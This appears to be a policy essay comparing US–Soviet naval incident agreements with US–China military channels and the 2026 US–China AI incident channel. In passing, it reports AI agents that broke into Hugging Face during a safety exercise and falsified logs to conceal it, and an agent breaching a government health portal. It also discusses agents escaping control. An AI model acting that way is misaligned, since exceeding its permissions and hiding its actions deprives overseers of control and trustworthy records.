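At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, the Americans complained about dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. According to Kan, the Chinese officers rejected the possibility of an accident, saying that any collision would be the Americans' fault for being there. An INCSEA review could hardly have worked on that basis, because its delegates had to accept that their own captains sometimes made mistakes.

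China agreed to a defence telephone link in November 2007, after years of American requests, and the two sides completed the arrangement in February 2008. In July 2011 Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still wished he could "pick up the phone" in a crisis. To use the link, a caller must give notice, wait for the other side to agree to talk, and then settle a time. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that the procedure allows 48 hours for a response. By comparison, Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages over the Washington–Moscow hotline in just over three hours on 10 June 1967.

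The link did help in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, partly credit the unofficial contacts through which the Pentagon had learned of these fears.

### The codes of 2014

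Naval chiefs from around the western Pacific had considered a multilateral version of INCSEA in 1994. They dropped the idea but kept the part about signals, and in 2000 a working group produced a Code for Unalerted Encounters at Sea. The code contained a common set of signals, an instruction to keep a safe distance and advice against simulated attacks. The Chinese navy blocked its adoption in September 2012. In April 2014, the navy accepted a version that replaced "Unalerted" with "Unplanned" when it hosted the meeting in Qingdao.

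That November Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two memoranda at a summit in Beijing. One encourages the two militaries to notify each other of major activities. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters, and its ban on aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes closely follows INCSEA. The first rules covered encounters between ships, and an annex on aircraft followed in September 2015. Under the MMCA, the two sides were to review each year's incidents.

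By 2016 the United States and China had written agreements covering nearly everything that those between Washington and Moscow covered. Dangerous encounters continued, which suggests that missing rules had not been the main problem. That year the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them. In 2018 a Chinese warship nearly collided with the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

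Mark Valencia, an American scholar attached to a research institute on Hainan, points out in *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* (Eurasia Review) that the codes and memoranda with China still use "should" and "may", where INCSEA uses the binding word "shall". He also complains that the rules for aircraft let pilots decide what counts as "safe separation". That complaint applies to INCSEA too, since the Americans had refused to put fixed distances in it.

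The memorandum on encounters also lets each side keep its own view of military activity in the economic zone. The negotiators needed that clause to reach agreement, but it meant that a Chinese and an American pilot could both accept the rules and still disagree about whether the American had a right to be there.

### Suspended and resumed

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart. China's foreign ministry then cancelled the MMCA meetings, the defence policy talks and planned talks between regional commanders. Its complaint was about Taiwan, not the behaviour of ships or aircraft.

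In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, asked for a call over the defence telephone link, which the Americans had thought was meant for such incidents. Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, refused, and his ministry said that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere".

Xi agreed to reopen the military channels when he met Joe Biden in California in November 2023. Their agreement included calls between regional commanders, which the Americans were still pressing for in May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2024). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, and General Wu Yanan, who commanded Chinese forces around the South China Sea, finally spoke in September 2024. The same month, the two sides met in Beijing for their 18th round of defence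 policy talks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024).

The agenda did not widen much. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, told Defense One in December 2024 that China had explicitly refused to discuss its military modernisation. He also found the talks on space and cyber risks inadequate. The Watch reports that officers held MMCA talks in Shanghai in April 2025 about unsafe Chinese conduct at sea and in the air. The two governments were sharply raising tariffs on each other that month. The trade war evidently did not stop the meetings, although a visit to Taiwan had done so earlier.

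Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, overstated the case in October 2025 when he wrote that China had resisted "establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road", since China had signed the 2014 memoranda. But he was right that American officials still had no crisis link they could rely on. In early November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the Chinese defence minister and announced another set of military channels. Freeman and McFarland called this a ritual unlikely to have much practical effect.

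### Why the channels failed in crises

The simplest explanation is that the two governments disagree about what foreign militaries may do in China's economic zone. China says that American surveillance there threatens its security and that it may restrict such activity. The United States says that a coastal state's rights in the zone cover resources, and that foreign navies may sail and collect intelligence there as they do on the high seas. *The Japan-China Maritime and Air Communication Mechanism*, by Ross, describes how this disagreement affects the MMCA meetings, where the American officers talk about particular manoeuvres and the Chinese officers reply that their forces acted because the Americans were operating in the zone.

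China's practice has not always matched its legal position. Its navy operated in the American economic zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2012, and in 2014 it sent an intelligence ship to watch an exercise off Hawaii in which other Chinese ships were taking part as guests. As the Chinese navy sails further from home, it may come to value the freedom to operate in other countries' economic zones, as the Soviet navy did, but China still disputed that freedom in 2025.

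A related explanation is that Beijing thinks safety rules would help the Americans spy. If every flight along the coast carries some risk of a collision, US commanders may send fewer planes or keep them further away. A reliable hotline would make a collision less dangerous and give commanders less reason to hold back. Freeman and McFarland compare this fear to the idea that seatbelts encourage speeding. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, also thinks Chinese leaders worry about encouraging surveillance near their coast.

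Paparo said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews were under orders to be more aggressive, in the hope that American forces would leave. If he is right, China benefits from the danger that a safety agreement is supposed to reduce. The evidence comes mostly from American commanders and scholars, since no Chinese orders are public. Other American commanders said in 2013 and 2014 that most encounters were safe, so China probably wants to make the patrols uncomfortable without causing crashes.

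Many of the vessels involved in these incidents do not belong to the Chinese navy. In March 2009 a Chinese naval intelligence ship, two patrol ships from civilian agencies and two cargo ships surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. The cargo crews tried to snag the cable that the *Impeccable* was towing and then stopped in front of it, forcing an emergency halt. A Chinese admiral at an annual review could have said that those crews were not his. Kan reports that the 2014 memorandum on encounters also covered coastguards, but it did not cover fishing boats and cargo ships. This gap explains some of the incidents at sea, though not the interceptions by military aircraft.

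China also sends signals by not answering calls and by suspending contacts. It broke off military exchanges after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure". According to the Jamestown Foundation article, when Beijing doesn't answer, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. Milley's 2020 call fits that theory, because China then feared an attack and wanted to hear from him.

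Relying on this would be risky for an American commander. Freeman and McFarland give another reason for the silence: no Chinese official will speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. In 2001 Prueher would have waited just as long whether the ministry was sending a message or had no instructions. The February 2023 refusal is clearer because the Chinese defence ministry gave a political reason for it.

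Some Chinese scholars attribute China's reluctance to unequal power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had balanced militaries, while China is weaker and so cannot be as open about crisis management. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that China puts building up its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance, and wants to keep its forces secret. Secrecy is a good reason to refuse inspections, but a telephone call after a collision reveals very little about a country's forces. The Chinese navy also grew enormously between 2001 and 2023, yet its leaders were no more willing to answer calls in 2023 than in 2001.

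### The argument over a Chinese INCSEA

Admiral Timothy Keating proposed an incidents-at-sea agreement with China in 2007, while the Senate was considering him for the Pacific command. After the *Impeccable* incident, Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, argued that such an agreement could oblige China's top leaders to accept rules to prevent collisions.

Pedrozo, a retired navy captain and lawyer who had worked at the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations, argued in 2012 against a similar agreement with China. His strongest argument, a legal one, was that INCSEA worked because both superpowers wanted their ships to be free to go anywhere, whereas China wanted American surveillance near its coast to end. He expected Chinese negotiators to demand minimum distances from the coast, then fewer flights and finally none. The Americans had refused a similar Soviet demand, but he doubted that a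 later US delegation would refuse China.

He also argued that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the civilian vessels behind most of the recent harassment. It would treat the Chinese navy as the equal of the American one, which he said it wasn't, and might help the Chinese navy win a larger share of China's defence budget. He thought a Cold War-style agreement would define the relationship as hostile. He added that China had broken other promises, such as one to notify Japan before doing research in Japanese waters, and that the existing rules, including the code for unalerted encounters, were enough.

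These arguments are not all consistent. If China ignores the rules it has already accepted, those rules are not enough, although Pedrozo could answer that it would ignore a new agreement too. A few months after his article appeared, the Chinese navy blocked the code he had recommended. His point about status may also be a reason for an agreement, since the prestige he wanted to deny the Chinese navy was one reason the Soviet navy kept coming to the reviews.

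Valencia answered several of the objections in 2018. He thought the label mattered less if a new Cold War had already begun, and that binding language would force the two governments to face their disagreement about the law. He noted that after the Black Sea collisions of 1988, the American and Soviet delegations also found that they read the law of the sea differently, and their recommendations led to a compromise. But by then Moscow had a worldwide navy and a leader who wanted better relations with Washington. Valencia accepted that most encounters with China are deliberate and that ending them would take a political compromise.

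Another reason Winkler favoured a new agreement was that the MMCA and the later memoranda bind only the two defence ministries, whereas INCSEA was an accord between governments. He thinks this made it easier for China's leaders to order their ministry to break off contact. A summit agreement might make that politically harder, but it could not prevent it, since the leaders who signed the agreement would also decide whether to suspend it.

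### Compared with the Soviet case

| | US and Soviet navies, 1972–1991 | US and Chinese forces, 1998–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Mostly agreed on the high seas | Disputed within 200 nautical miles of China |
| Where they met | Many oceans | Mostly near China |
| What the other side wanted | Standing, and safer encounters | Fewer American patrols |
| Who did the harassing | Mainly naval crews | Navy, air force, civilian agencies and private crews |
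| Rules of conduct | Binding, from the start | Voluntary, from 2014 |
| Complaints | Attachés and private reviews | Private meetings, and often public accusations |
| Interruptions | One late review, in 1985 | Repeated, over Taiwan and other disputes |

The binding rules probably mattered less than the items in the first three rows of the table. Soviet and American captains who followed the other side's ships could expect to be followed themselves before long, so each navy gained when the other behaved better. Off the Chinese coast, the Americans nearly always do the watching, so Chinese officers have less to gain from making it safer.

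Publicity has also made it harder to admit mistakes. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two INCSEA reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral concede that a pilot had broken the agreement and would be punished. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would say the same about a close pass that people had already seen online. The confidentiality promised under the MMCA helps little once the accusation is public.

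China accepts military hotlines elsewhere. At least six connect Chinese and Indian officers along their disputed border, and local commanders can use them immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. Each army has soldiers within reach of the other, which supports the view that China's willingness to use hotlines depends more on whether both sides are at risk than on any general dislike of them.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) remains in force and has helped the United States and China resume military contact after crises, but it has not given them dependable contact during a crisis. Either government can end it with three months' notice, and neither has done so. Its scope has also stayed narrow. In both respects it resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). It even looks more active, since officers met under the MMCA in 2025 and INCSEA has no publicly recorded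 review after 2021. But China has repeatedly suspended the MMCA meetings when relations were worst, and there is little evidence that the meetings made encounters safer.

The difference also shows in which side a suspension hurts. A navy that cancelled an INCSEA review lost its own chance to complain. With China, it was usually the Americans who wanted the meetings, so Beijing could punish Washington by cancelling them and later offer to resume them as a concession. Kan reports that some American critics worried US officials had given the Chinese military leverage by valuing the contacts so highly. In 1985, the Soviet navy returned to the talks about six months late. After August 2022, China did not agree to resume talks for fifteen months, until the two presidents met.

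## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2023–2026

The United States and China announced the AI incident channel in September 2026, after three years of talks about AI that had produced little. At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on the risks of advanced AI, but did not say which risks they meant. Xi also reopened the military links at that summit.

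### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials met only once under the Woodside agreement, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who was responsible for North America at the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese one.

The Americans wanted to discuss how advanced systems might fail or help people do harm, and they complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegates complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, including controls on advanced chips in place since October 2022. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

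As in the maritime safety talks, the two sides disagreed about the meeting's purpose. The Americans tried to keep safety separate from technological competition, while the Chinese saw the chip controls as part of the subject. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called scepticism about official AI dialogue "appropriate" and noted that former US officials shared it.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary of the meeting repeated this. The governments gave no further details, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). The promise was easy to make, or "shallow" in the terms of Downs and his co-authors, because neither government was known to want software to make that decision.

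Scott Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told News Times that Washington was at first relaxed about including China in safety discussions, partly because it was confident of its lead. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a powerful model, and American policymakers fully recognised that Chinese AI could affect US national security. The Trump administration then cited winning the race against China as a reason to loosen regulation at home.

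### Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

Interest in talks returned in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

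Both governments therefore had reason to fear AI-enabled cyberattacks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that China, which had no early access to Mythos, worried that somebody might use it to break into Chinese software and financial systems. Anthropic had refused Beijing access in April, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*.

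Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, China suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, a vice finance minister. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) argued that each country had an interest in stopping the other from turning AI tools against it or letting a rogue system loose, but might not trust the other to follow any rules.

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the following week. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* also reported that Bessent, describing the dialogue's purpose, said he wanted a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

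That aim suited two rivals because neither had to give up anything it wanted. According to the same report, they agreed on little else. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a company that made AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

### Runaway agents and the September talks

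In July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, when they were supposed to be taking part in a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents joined the attack and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before these incidents, but the incidents probably influenced what it covered. In May Bessent spoke mainly of keeping models away from non-state actors. By September he also listed runaway agents among the dangers on which the two governments needed a common understanding.

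By 21 July the two sides were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent's counterpart was now He Lifeng, who as a vice premier outranked Liao.

Shortly before the talks, Bessent said he wanted to avoid shared risks and a split into two separate systems. He expected to discuss both closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (ifeng, *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”*, 2026, relaying an Axios report). That week the Chinese foreign ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development, as the Trump administration had, and warned against spreading panic.

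Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI, including talks on an emergency line, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, and not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

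China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The meeting was part of the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Putting AI under the trade negotiators had practical advantages, since they already met regularly and had direct access to their leaders. Bessent was also responsible for banks, one of the likely targets of an AI-driven attack. But the arrangement tied the AI talks to a relationship in which both governments routinely use threats. The navies had their own meetings under INCSEA, so a quarrel over grain or tariffs did not automatically end those meetings. If Washington and Beijing broke off the trade consultations, they would have to find another forum for AI.

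### Two announcements

The White House announced the channel late on Friday 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own account the next day, which the foreign ministry titled *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The wording in all but the last row of the table comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

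| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |

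Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration's official term for AI is "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "AI".

So far the difference is mostly in the labels, because American officials say they mean the same technology. It could matter if someone later reads "super intelligence" in its older sense of a machine far more capable than any human. An American official might then argue that a fault in an ordinary AI system was not an SI incident and needed no warning. The governments could avoid this problem by listing the kinds of incident they mean.

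The announcements were much less detailed than the 1963 hotline agreement, which had an annex that covered everything down to the spare parts. Neither government has said:

- who will operate the channel
- how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other
- what a warning must contain
- what either side must do after sending or receiving one

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start working. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison is premature because the announcements did not say whether officials would telephone, write or use some other means.

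The channel's purpose is closer to that of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents than to the hotline's. Unlike the 1971 agreement, the September announcements, as published, did not require either country to report anything.

### How a warning might travel

If an AI agent escaped onto the internet during testing at an American company and disrupted a hospital in Chengdu, the company would have to realise that its agent was responsible before Washington could warn Beijing.

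That could take time, especially if the agent falsifies its logs, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Until the company finds out, Beijing might wonder whether the US government was behind the attack. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has also cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The problem is worse with open weights, because the developer may not know who is running the model.

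The company would then have to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China still has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. Trump has said that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A reporting rule would be a much smaller burden than a limit on development, but he would still have to accept that it wouldn't stifle AI.

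Next, officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

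The Chengdu case would meet both tests. If the breach of the Australian health portal had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning and more practice, but it might overwhelm the staff with minor break-ins and would force companies to disclose more of their failures. With a high threshold, staff on both sides might have to use the channel for the first time during a crisis. The Washington–Moscow operators had exchanged test messages for almost four years before the Six-Day War.

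Triolo suggested that dedicated technical staff send the warnings, working either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. These suggestions are compatible if the technical staff handle most incidents and refer the worst to the leaders. But Chinese officials have often stayed silent in a crisis until the top leadership settled on a response. Technical staff would need permission in advance to acknowledge a message and ask questions, or the channel could be as slow as the defence telephone link.

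Deciding what to share would also be difficult. To protect other hospitals, Chinese engineers would want to know how the agent got in and how to recognise it. The Americans might hesitate to explain, because the details could reveal a company's methods or a flaw that Chinese intelligence could exploit elsewhere. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when tension was high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

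After the warning, the Americans would presumably try to stop the agent, and the Chinese would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government whose company has caused an accident has good reason to report it quickly, before the other side mistakes it for an attack, but a government that ordered an attack has no reason to announce it and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

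Attacks by criminals or terrorists are an intermediate case. Both governments may want to stop them, but each may suspect the other of protecting the culprits. The American message to Moscow about hacking in 2016 showed that a link can do little once one side has decided the other acted on purpose.

### What the experts expected

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

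The one meeting in Geneva failed, which supports McGuire's caution. But the two governments went on to promise a channel even as their competition grew fiercer, so competition alone cannot determine what is possible. Fear of Mythos and of runaway agents probably explains the change. The promise also required very little of them, and they had yet to make the harder choices about thresholds and disclosure.

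The other experts VOA interviewed had modest hopes for the November talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about each side's view of the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson did not expect a breakthrough, but thought that even a small agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. This resembles the old expectation of spillover, whereas McGuire's view implies that the channel will stay narrow if it survives at all.

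Bessent described the channel in similarly limited terms in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November. He said it would let either side give the other timely warning of serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He wanted the two powers to combine competition with responsible leadership. In September he had talked of avoiding a split into two systems, but the channel he described in November could work even if that split happened.

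### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

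The Chinese account was much more general. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Global Times did not report him mentioning military decisions. A second VOA article reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

Bessent's remarks are the only public source for the military part, and he had a political reason to present the trip as a success. He may well have reported the conversation accurately, and nothing in the Chinese account contradicts him. The Lima statement of 2024 dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is better evidence of an agreement because both governments put it in writing.

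Even if both presidents meant what Bessent said, his two phrases do not require the same thing. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile because a human would be too slow, while "major military actions" would probably exclude it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raised the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not explained how anyone would check compliance either.

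Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still be involved in every decision, as Bessent's wording requires, but might do little more than approve what the machine recommends.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules targeted Chinese organisations that rented computing power in overseas data centres instead of buying the restricted hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. In August 2022, by contrast, Beijing had cancelled military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

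### The dialogue planned for 27 November

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it in person and online through the trade consultations. No other known report gave that date. On 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still said only that the dialogue was due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would go well beyond reporting accidents.

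It is not clear whether the dialogue took place. No public report found up to early December describes a meeting on 27 November or its outcome. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in December that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit.

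Officials may have met privately or postponed the talks. United Daily News wrote that the September agreement set a fourth-quarter deadline, which would give them until the end of December, although both governments had publicly said November. There is no evidence that the chip rules caused a delay. The older military channel was easier to follow that month. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that officers from both countries held their maritime safety talks in Shanghai in the same week as the summit.

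The trade consultations also had a deadline. Bessent had said in September that the two countries would extend their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, so it was due to expire in January 2027.

At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged the two governments to put the incident mechanism into practice. He said they should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Both questions were open when they announced the channel in September.

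## Whether lasting narrowness is enough for AI risk

If Washington and Beijing answer Gong Ke's questions about definitions and reporting, they will be able to warn each other of AI accidents while remaining free to build whatever they like. Some analysts think rivals should aim for exactly this, while others call it a beginning, far too little, or a trap. They disagree largely because they have different dangers in mind. A prompt warning could keep a runaway agent from starting a war, but it would help much less with a system that nobody could switch off.

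### Living with a rival

Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues for keeping the dialogue narrow. The paper supports talks but urges the United States to sign nothing. It says the Cold War hotline was valuable because it kept adversaries in contact during crises, and that nobody should have expected it to produce treaties. By that standard, an AI channel would not be a failure just because it never expanded.

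In November, Scott Bessent similarly separated military AI from competition over chips. He said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he defended tighter limits on chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Americans had also left chip export controls out of the alert system they proposed in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Keeping the subjects apart lets Beijing accept a warning about an accident without accepting the chip controls.

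Philosophers call an arrangement like this a modus vivendi: the parties keep it because it suits their interests, without sharing the reasons or values behind it. The British philosopher John Gray defended the idea in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that there are many good ways to live and that reason can't always rank them, so toleration should aim at peaceful coexistence instead of agreement on the best one. He applied this to political regimes too, though he thought some were bad enough to lose any claim to legitimacy. On Gray's view, a pact between Washington and Beijing doesn't need to bring their values closer to be complete.

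The American philosopher John Rawls thought peace of this kind was fragile. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he gave the example of a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each keeps the treaty because breaking it would leave it worse off, but is ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions change. He compared this to the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century, who would have stopped tolerating each other once one side could win. He wanted an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the terms for moral reasons and would keep supporting them even if their own side became dominant.

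The naval record is a fair test of this objection because the balance of power at sea changed greatly as the Soviet fleet grew after 1972 and the Russian fleet shrank after 1991. The US Navy went on meeting the Russians under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) for decades, presumably because a collision is just as bad for a captain from the bigger navy. If the agreement had depended on a balance between the two fleets, the US Navy should have lost interest in the 1990s.

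Rawls was right that this kind of peace depends on the parties' interests, but if he meant that a shift in power ends it, he was wrong about INCSEA. China's conduct supports him on interests, since Beijing had less to gain from safer encounters and repeatedly suspended the talks. An AI incident channel could therefore survive a change in which country leads, as long as AI agents from either country can still damage the other's hospitals and banks.

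### Starting small

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, wrote that nothing can replace direct talks between the two governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* goes further and proposes a working group that starts with easy forms of information sharing but "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation", the kind of process Ernst Haas called spillover.

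*The Closing Window* (2026) explains how a narrow agreement might grow. The two governments would tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. That would help each judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. It would also make later inspections easier to accept, because a government that has already disclosed a data centre's location gives up a little less by letting an inspector in.

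The dialogue may already be widening a little. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had recommended starting with tests, which it compared to car crash tests. It noted that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

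Rawls also thought that a settlement could grow, because people who accept it grudgingly may come to value it after living under it for long enough. The Cold War record suggests that this takes a long time, though, since most of the growth came only after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. Warships changed slowly enough for the 1972 rules to remain useful in the meantime, but AI may change too fast for that. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the US and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks after May 2024, given how fast AI was advancing.

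### Limits on what companies build

Abiri points out that a warning works only after something has gone wrong. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September talks consider slowing development itself. People who think advanced AI could permanently escape human control have the strongest reason to want this, because such an escape might leave no one alive to act on a warning.

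The most detailed alternative comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have prohibited it.

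Inspectors could enforce this because training needs thousands of specialised chips. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the coalition would also have to ban some research, which is harder to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblowers, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is entirely about this problem.

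They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, that it would give up the American lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. The agreement would also need a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the START treaty as perhaps the closest precedent and compares possible conditions for lifting the limits, including a fixed date and a period without AI incidents. Such a period would be weak evidence of safety, though, because the limits themselves might have prevented incidents.

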